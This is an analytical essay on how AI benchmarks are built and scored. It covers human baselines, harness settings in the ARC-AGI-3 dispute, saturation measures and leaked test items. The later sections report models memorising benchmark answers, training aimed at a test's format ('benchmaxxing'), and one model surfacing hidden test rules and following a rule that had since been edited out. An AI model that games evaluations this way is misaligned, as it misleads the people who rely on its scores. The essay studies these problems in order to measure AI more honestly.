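A designer could keep dropping mastered tasks and report 65% until AI was doing nearly everything in the office. Expert exams have a similar problem when they keep only the questions that models fail, which makes the models look worse than they are. A simple remedy is to publish both the score on the current tasks and the share of all tasks ever included that AI can now do. The designer should still retest the retired tasks occasionally, since a newer model might do worse on some of them.

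### Why scores on similar work differ so much

GDPval's 74% and the Remote Labor Index's 4% came from the same month and roughly the same generation of models. Both benchmarks use self-contained briefs that give the AI all the information it needs and little else, so the briefs can't explain the difference. Both also use human judges to compare the AI's work with a professional's.

Brand and Burnham give two other explanations. The Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long on average, and models were worse at producing images, video and 3D objects than text. The second has held up better, because the Center for AI Safety later found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The restrictive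 test conditions in the early rounds probably lowered the scores too.

Self-contained briefs matter more when people infer from a high score that AI can do the job. An employee rarely gets complete instructions with exactly the right files attached, and often has to find last year's version, work out which of two spreadsheets is current, and know how the boss likes results presented. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor, includes some of this mess, with duplicate files and material from unrelated projects. Its tasks take people two hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the top score in February was only 30%. This is weak evidence that missing or messy context makes work harder for AI, because Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder and had an AI grade the results.

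Results vary widely even within a single occupation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A benchmark designer could conclude that AI can nearly do the job or that it is far from able to, depending on whether they sampled only the checks or only the inference code.

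Benchmarks need quick, repeatable scoring, so designers favour tasks with clear answers, which Ho compares to searching under a streetlight. Ease of grading also affects which skills AI developers improve, because they can train models more easily on tasks that a computer can check. In Epoch's October tests, models did better on coding and data analysis than on designing informative experiments or working out a house style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

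AI is improving quickly at open-ended work too. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects only people can judge well, rose more than sixfold in nine months. The top score on GDPx rose from 12% to 19.3% within a month. Mollick, who called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, no longer sees its unevenness as a matter of simple errors or hallucinations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

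Even so, AI can get much better at open-ended work while the gap between that work and its performance on mathematics and code widens. Whether AI can replace a worker depends less on that gap than on how close its work comes to the employer's standard. Measured against that standard, AI has improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, but Epoch's November results show that even the newest models haven't met the standard of one fairly ordinary office.

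AI may meet the standard on more tasks without eliminating the job. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI saturated these benchmarks, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Ho gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If AI gets better at writing the questions, the host's most valuable skill becomes asking good follow-ups. Some of this shift has already begun. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *one in five workers delegate work to ai*, a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, at 7.1%. A benchmark built from last year's jobs will therefore include some work that people no longer do and miss the work that replaced it.

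## Comparing people and AI on equal terms

A claim that AI matches people at some task depends on a human score and an AI score, and either can change by tens of points when only the test conditions change. A benchmark designer therefore has to control those conditions for both people and AI, or at least report where they differ.

### How to measure people

A human baseline begins with recruiting people from the group the claim is about, but researchers often take whoever is easy to find. *PICon* (2026), which tests how consistent AI personas are in interviews, had participants recruit other participants for its human baseline. The resulting group was mostly in their 20s to 40s and disproportionately Korean. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 fact checkers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They already had experience evaluating AI, so their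 scores would not represent typical adults well.

The number of people who try an item limits how precisely a designer can estimate its difficulty. If half of all adults could solve an item and six of them try it, the standard error of the observed success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points. These errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of items, but only if different people answer different items. If the same six people answer everything, their individual strengths affect the whole score.

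*PICon* recruited in waves and stopped at 63 people, when the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next. This sensibly avoids paying for more people than necessary, but the check was weak. The last comparison was between a pool of 53 people and a pool of 63 that included the same 53, so only a very unusual final wave could have changed the averages significantly.

Pay affects how hard people try. The fact checkers earned £15 an hour whether or not their answers were right, and spent about three minutes on each item. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize paid people $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. It first gave them a tutorial on the interface so that they wouldn't fail a puzzle because they didn't know how to use it.

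A human baseline depends on which tools people are allowed to use. The fact checkers could search the internet and consult AI, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. That may be how people work now, but it means the baseline measures people with access to AI, so a model that falls short of it might still beat people working alone.

Finally, some people quit or stop paying attention. Suppose 80 out of 100 recruits try hard and score 85%, while the other 20 click at random and score 25%. The baseline is 73% with everyone included and 85% without the random clickers. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of ability, provided the researchers identify them with attention checks written beforehand and not by their low scores. Leaving out people who quit because the items are too hard, however, makes the group look more capable than it is.

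### What published baselines leave out

Published reports rarely include enough detail to judge any of this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from across AI evaluation and found that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI.

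Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, reduced each question to two answer choices, and had people answer them under four conditions.

| What people saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then the picture for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| Picture for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
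| Question, then the picture for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition, which gave people just 80 milliseconds, and only 6 did in the last, where people scored highest. Few designers would set such a short limit, so the full 14-point range in human scores exaggerates the problem. But showing the question before the picture raised people's scores by five points when they could take their time. On the retested questions, their scores fell by 16 to 21 points when the number of answer choices went from two back to the original two to five.

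Even the most generous condition doesn't show the best that people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, people scored at most 60.6% in Kang and colleagues' test, although the benchmark's designers had reported 98.95%. The two tests used different sets of questions and answer formats, and people in Kang and colleagues' test couldn't zoom in. A model that beats people under those conditions may be ahead because the screens limited how much detail people could see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom when details matter, or else labelling the human score as limited by the display.

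### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, has an unusually well-documented human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which are in the benchmark. The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and played about nine games each. They received $115–140 plus $5 for every game they completed. ARC Prize asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off at 30. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on.

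According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI got the same information about the available actions, and neither was told that the test came from ARC Prize. ARC Prize excluded some participants who rushed through the games, apparently looking for easy ones because they had misunderstood the bonus. It also counted only attempts of more than 30 actions, so the results omit anyone who gave up almost immediately.

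ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people independently completed all its levels. About ten people usually tried each game. The rule screens out games that are broken or baffling, but a game can pass it even if most people fail. If each of ten players has the same chance *p* of completing a game, the chance that at least two do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

A game that 42% of people can complete has a 96% chance of passing, and one that only 20% can complete still has a 62% chance. The chance also depends heavily on how many people try. A game that 10% of people can complete has a 26% chance of passing with ten players and a 97% chance with fifty.

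### Scoring a level by hand

ARC Prize's scoring rule, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an AI takes on a level with the number people took. For each level,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline. The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even.

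Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 18, 24, 30 and 55 actions. The baseline is 24. An AI that takes 30 actions has an efficiency of 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, and scores 0.8², or 64%. One that takes 48 scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the efficiency because it thinks a system that needs twice as many actions as people should get less than half the credit.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64% on the fourth and never completes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 15, or about 57%. The benchmark score is the average across games.

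An AI that plays a level more efficiently than the baseline can score up to 115% on it, which can make up for a weaker level elsewhere, but no game can count for more than 100%. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the limit too, which would allow 132%, but the text of the report and ARC Prize's documentation both say 115%.)

The rule was stricter at launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that until April 14 the baseline was the second-best person on each level, and scores on each level were capped at 100%. In the example above, the baseline would have been 18, and the AI would have scored 36% instead of 64%. ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the best route out of reach, so the baseline depended partly on luck. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't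 score 100% overall. ARC Prize says the changes raised the scores of both people and AI by only about half a percentage point.

### Solvable by people, but hard for the average person

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be true. Suppose ten people try a game with one level, and four complete it, in 20, 25, 30 and 40 actions. The game counts as solvable because at least two people succeeded. The baseline is 30 actions, so the three who took 30 or fewer score 100%, and the one who took 40 scores 56%. The other six score zero, so the average is about 36%.

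The records for the 25 public games show the same pattern. Everyone who tried r11l completed it, but only 6 of 13 players completed ls20, the maze game, and only 2 of 14 completed bp35. Overall, people completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The average score can be higher than that because players get credit for levels they finish before getting stuck.

Since ARC Prize revised or dropped every game that failed its rule, the 100% was guaranteed before anyone tested an AI. It shows that untrained people can work out the games. The 48% is a better guide to how a typical participant would do, though it probably understates what people can do when they try hard. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed, and giving up cost a player at most a $5 bonus.

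Other benchmarks of abstract reasoning have a similar gap between what a group can solve and what one person can. *H-ARC* (2024) gave 1,729 online workers five puzzles each from the first version of ARC-AGI, with three tries per puzzle. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, had six people attempt each of its 200 tasks. One task depended on knowing Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and only one of the six solved it. For ARC-AGI-2, the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that ARC Prize's own data imply a human score of about 53%, not the 100% on its leaderboard.

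| Benchmark | Solved by someone in the group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation set (*H-ARC*) | 98.8% (at least one person) | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% (at least two people) | about 53% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100% (at least two people) | about 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| *ARCANA* | 96% (at least two people) | 69.0% |

The leaderboard's human score for version 1 was 98%, and according to the same post it came from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. Next to the 100% for version 2, that score makes the newer puzzles look slightly easier for people, although ARC Prize designed them to be harder.

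An online critic, momom2, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. The critic is right that the two numbers aren't on the same scale. At launch, a fair comparison would have been about 48% against under 1%, still a very large gap. The critic goes too far in saying that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI matches the best human, since the baseline is now a median and an AI that needs 50% more actions still gets 44% of the credit. But because the score has a maximum of 100%, it can't show how far an AI is ahead of people. With its reasoning preserved between moves, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average.

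### What the AI may use

An AI's score depends on its test conditions just as much as a person's does, mainly on the memory, tools, attempts and money it is given. What counts as fair depends on the claim being tested, so a fair test doesn't always give people and AI the same things.

The people who played ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so ARC Prize doesn't give models those tools by default. It also rules out web search, which could leak the held-out games. It can't fully enforce these limits, because a company could run tools on its own servers without anyone outside knowing. Withholding tools would make less sense for a claim about paid work, because professionals use ordinary software. The Remote Labor Index became a better test when the AI could use that software too.

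Extra attempts can raise a score without any improvement in the model. A system that completes each game 40% of the time will complete 64% of them on average if the tester runs each game twice and keeps the better result. People had one attempt at each ARC-AGI-3 game, and ARC Prize likewise reports a single run of each model. Reporting a single run prevents cherry-picking, but luck still affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% and 87% in two runs of the same 15 retail customer-service tasks with identical settings.

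ARC Prize also stops a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the human median. People had a time limit but no limit on actions. ARC Prize argues that the cutoff barely affects scores, because a model that slow would get at most 4% for the level. But players have to finish each level to reach the next, so a model stopped on an early level could lose much more if it would have done well on later ones.

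Comparisons should also limit spending, or at least record it. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Its main test of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 for 55 held-out games, or about $475 per game. The ratio depends on what counts as a cost, since most of the human fee pays for people's time. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if priced as electricity.

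ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less, according to the leaderboard's notes. Yet each of the twelve Astra results ARC Prize published cost more than $17,000. When testers waive the cap for the best model, it no longer keeps comparisons equal, although here the most expensive runs didn't get the best scores.

The harness controls most of these conditions, and its effects can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap on a related benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% when testers made little effort to get the best out of it and 62.2%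 when they made more.

A different harness can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second estimate was very uncertain. The paper recommends testing models in several harnesses when the claim is about the models themselves. If the claim is about a product that comes with its own harness, testing the model in that harness is enough.

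### The harness dispute

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it tested every model with the same short prompt and no special software. It wanted to measure the model's general ability rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. It also argued that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with each new kind of task. Using the same setup would also make models from different companies comparable.

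In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the held-out games. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. On the public games, it scored 13.3% under the official harness. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found two problems with its memory.

After every action, the harness kept the model's move and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 screens at most.

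OpenAI turned on two settings in its programming interface. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that testing with these settings was fairer because it trains its models to work this way and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

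The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison wasn't like for like, because OpenAI had run its own test on the public games, whereas ARC Prize's official scores come from held-out ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* says the held-out games are harder, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public ones are. Sol's two scores under the official harness are consistent with the held-out games being harder.

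ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reported a remaining dispute over whether the harness used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the same setup would have disadvantaged OpenAI's model.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was tolerable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

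When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the held-out games with both the standard harness and the provider adapter, which includes the two features OpenAI had turned on for Sol.

| Model | Games | Official or standard harness | Reasoning preserved and history compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Held-out | 7.8% | – |
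| GPT-6 Astra | Held-out | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%. Part of that difference comes from the harness, because Astra scored 62.7% under the same harness that Sol used.

Constantin's title overstates the case, though. Preserving Sol's reasoning raised its score only to 38.3%, on games that may have been easier, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's near-perfect score. Astra's other results are better evidence that the harness matters. Even with its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter, well above its best score in the standard harness.

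Astra's lower scores in the standard harness also support OpenAI's explanation. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% with a low level of reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to work through the problem in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. With a low level of reasoning, the model may do some of that work in its hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

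The provider adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing AI with people, since people playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The closest human equivalent of the standard harness would be a relay in which a new player takes over after every move, with only the earlier players' notes and the recent screens. People would probably do much worse that way. The standard harness is still useful for testing how well a model decides what to write down, and for ranking models under one set of rules.

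Companies' own figures can change as well. OpenAI revised five of the measurements in its Astra announcement on launch day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese account of a story in Fortune. The model's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%. A spokesperson said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and that the corrected figures were OpenAI's best estimate of the performance customers would get. Variation of that size can halve an error rate of 4%, though it makes little difference to a score of 60%.

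### What to report beside a score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's abilities in chemistry and biology, asks developers to describe their human baseline and any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no baseline, they should explain why. A report that compares people with AI should state at least the following:

- how many people took part, in total and per item, who they were, and how the researchers recruited and paid them
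- how much time, practice and help they had, including any help from AI, and what they saw on the screen
- how many people quit, how many the researchers excluded, and on what grounds
- whether the human score is the average person's, the median among those who succeeded, or the share of items that anyone solved
- whether the designers used human results to choose the items
- whether the items were public or held-out, with separate scores if the test used both
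- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting
- what the harness let the model remember and use, and whether anyone built or adjusted it for this benchmark
- how many attempts the model had at each item, how many complete runs the testers did, and how they chose or combined the results
- the cost per item, any limit on spending or actions, and any exceptions to that limit
- the version of the scoring rule, and the date and effect of any later correction

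## Why hard benchmarks are solved so fast

Even a fair, well-reported comparison between people and AI can be out of date within months. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score without a provider's own settings rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. This is partly because AI is improving rapidly, and partly because of how designers choose and check test items and what developers train on.

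### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. A benchmark has stagnated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically but still well below the highest score that seems achievable. For example, the five best models on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, scored within about one point of each other at around 79%. They may have been stuck on the same hard questions, and scores could spread out again as models improve. Neither saturation nor stagnation is defined by comparison with human scores.

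Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of items. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

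Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Then s₁(1 − s₁) is 0.0475 and s₅(1 − s₅) is 0.09, and their sum is 0.1375. Dividing the sum by √400, or 20, and taking the square root gives an uncertainty of about 0.083. The gap between the two scores, 0.05, is about 0.60 times the uncertainty. The square of 0.60 is 0.36, so the index is e^(−0.36), or about 0.70.

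The index divides by √n, which is unusual. An ordinary standard error would divide by all 400 items, making the gap 2.7 times the uncertainty and the index 0.0007, which would indicate almost no saturation. Akhtar and colleagues reduced the weight of test size because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. But by ordinary statistics, the five-point gap in this example is probably real, even though the index puts the benchmark on the border of high saturation.

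When the team recalculated the index with every item at full weight, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated. It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest achievable. For example, LiveBench has an index value of 0.99, higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which the top five models all scored above 98%.

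### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks that AI developers and researchers commonly use. They rated 29 as highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Humanity's Last Exam got only 0.22, because the top five models' scores on it spanned 11.4 points.

In a statistical model that included every property the team examined, the most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of items. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. It may arise because developers have had more time to train for older benchmarks, or because AI has had more time to improve in general.

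The link with size is partly built into the index, because a larger n lowers the index for any given pair of scores. More items help separate models that are close in ability, but they don't make the tasks harder. A model that can do long division, for example, will do as well on ten thousand problems as on a hundred.

Private test sets gave no detectable protection against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple count would have been weak evidence that privacy helped. A better argument for their conclusion is that models can still improve, and developers can still train them on similar tasks, even when secrecy stops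 them from memorizing the answers.

Other common safeguards made no clear difference either. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts, however, seemed to last longer than others of a similar age, and the team gave ARC-AGI as an example. Since then, the best models have scored above 95% on its second version.

### Why scores rise so suddenly

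A benchmark score can shoot up even when the ability behind it grows steadily. Item response theory, the statistical method that Paquin and Jain applied to MMLU, usually describes the chance of answering an item correctly with a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope, a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above that level has an 88% chance, and a model one unit below it has a 12% chance.

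If every item has the same difficulty, the whole benchmark follows this curve. A model scores 5% when its ability is 1.47 units below the items' difficulty (the natural logarithm of 19, divided by the slope) and 95% when it is 1.47 units above. A model therefore needs to gain only about 2.9 units of ability to go from 5% to 95%.

Now suppose the difficulties are spread evenly over ten units. A model will solve nearly all the items well below its ability and almost none well above it. Each unit of improvement lets it solve only about another tenth of the items, so raising its score from 5% to 95% takes about 9.5 units.

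| Ability minus average difficulty | Score if all items are equally hard | Score if difficulties span ten units |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.03% | 11% |
| −2 | 2% | 30% |
| −1 | 12% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 70% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 89% |

If models gained one unit every four months, a hypothetical rate, scores would rise from 5% to 95% in a year on the first benchmark and in just over three years on the second. Someone watching only the first would see scores barely change for a long time and then jump, even though the models had improved steadily.

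A jump in scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the items vary in difficulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. With a slope of 2, that rise would mean a gain in ability of 1.3 units if the tasks were equally hard, or 5.7 units if their difficulties spanned ten units.

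### Tasks just beyond current models

Benchmark designers often unintentionally choose items of similar difficulty. They filter out the items that current models can solve, and they include few very hard ones because those are expensive to write and check. The remaining tasks are just beyond what today's models can do, so a modest improvement can let a model solve most of them at once.

El Filali and Bedar recommend a launch score between 0.1% and 10%, but a benchmark's lifespan varies widely within that range. The figures below assume equally hard items, a slope of 2 and the same pace of one unit every four months.

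| Best score at launch | Improvement needed to reach 95% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 units | 3 months |
| 10% | 2.6 units | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 4.9 units | 20 months |

El Filali and Bedar also describe a more extreme approach from Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Press suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a benchmark would last longer, but it couldn't rank models or show improvement while they all scored zero.

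### Practice on the format

Some of the rise in scores is clearly real progress, since GPT-6 Astra has solved open Erdős problems and done well on private ARC-AGI-3 games. It is hard to tell how much of the rise on an ordinary benchmark comes from the same improvement.

Developers can train a model for a benchmark without showing it the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and gives examples such as inventing similar items, tuning a model to the answer format, and guessing what the grader rewards. The model does improve at the tasks, but its score then poorly predicts its performance on tasks that look different, which is Chollet's objection to using training data to raise skill.

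Epoch AI describes the programming benchmark DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, which makes it less likely that models saw them in training. To look for this effect, the researchers repeated a test by Lo and Lo, who had altered 89 of the tasks. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

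Drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are consistent with the models having overfitted to the original tasks. The altered tasks may also have been somewhat harder, and the comparison included no human scores that could rule this out. Both models still kept more than four-fifths of their original scores, so most of their ability carried over.

### Leaked test items

Contamination lets a model score well by remembering the answers. One way to detect it is to let the model keep writing after it answers a question. *Benchleaking* did this with four base language models, which have gone through the first, largest stage of training but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question.

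After answering a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, sometimes wrote out the next questions in order, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it copied the misspelling "examble" from an official solution. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its official answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

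| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2% | 68.6% |

The adjustment moved ERNIE from first place to last. It is too harsh, though, because a model might have solved some leaked items without remembering them. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, and the model can surely solve a larger share of short programming problems than that. But a model may also remember an item well enough to answer it without being able to recite it, so low leak rates don't prove that the other models hadn't memorized test items.

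A model can recite a test item without having seen it in training. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, which, like the Winograd schemas, is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that has just seen one sentence can often produce the other by changing a word, so the researchers didn't treat these matches as a sign of contamination.

They also found hints of leakage in a model that had finished its training. One task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done through a computer's command line, is to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although they weren't in the task's instructions. Harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so this example isn't conclusive. But across 63 tasks, the model mentioned hidden rules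 while working on nine, compared with one for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behavior, had also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the newer model kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as a lucky guess.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had faulty items and leaked ones. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests taken from the project's own repair.

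Many of those tests rejected correct fixes, so in August 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a cleaned-up version. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on the new benchmark in most major model announcements. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned, so a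 fix that used any other name failed. In 26, the tests were too broad and checked for things the bug report hadn't asked for. In one case, the tests covered three bugs that the original repair had fixed, but the model was told about only one.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct fixes but couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%, so the best model was about three points from the highest score it could realistically reach, rather than the 19 points that separated it from 100%. Faulty items like these make a benchmark saturate early, because the top models' scores bunch together below 100% when only broken items are left to solve.

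GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's later release notes. On faulty items like this, a model trained on the answer has a large advantage over one that only programs well.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models to find out what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a fix from little more than the problem's ID number. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to elicit them, though OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

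*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that leaving out contaminated problems lowered the top ten systems' scores by up to 11.8% of their original value. The drop was below 10% on problems that take a person less than an hour, but above 20% on those that take one to four hours. If these figures are right, memorization helps most on the hardest problems, which are the ones that separate the best models. But some of what looks like memorization may be ordinary guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time on projects outside it.

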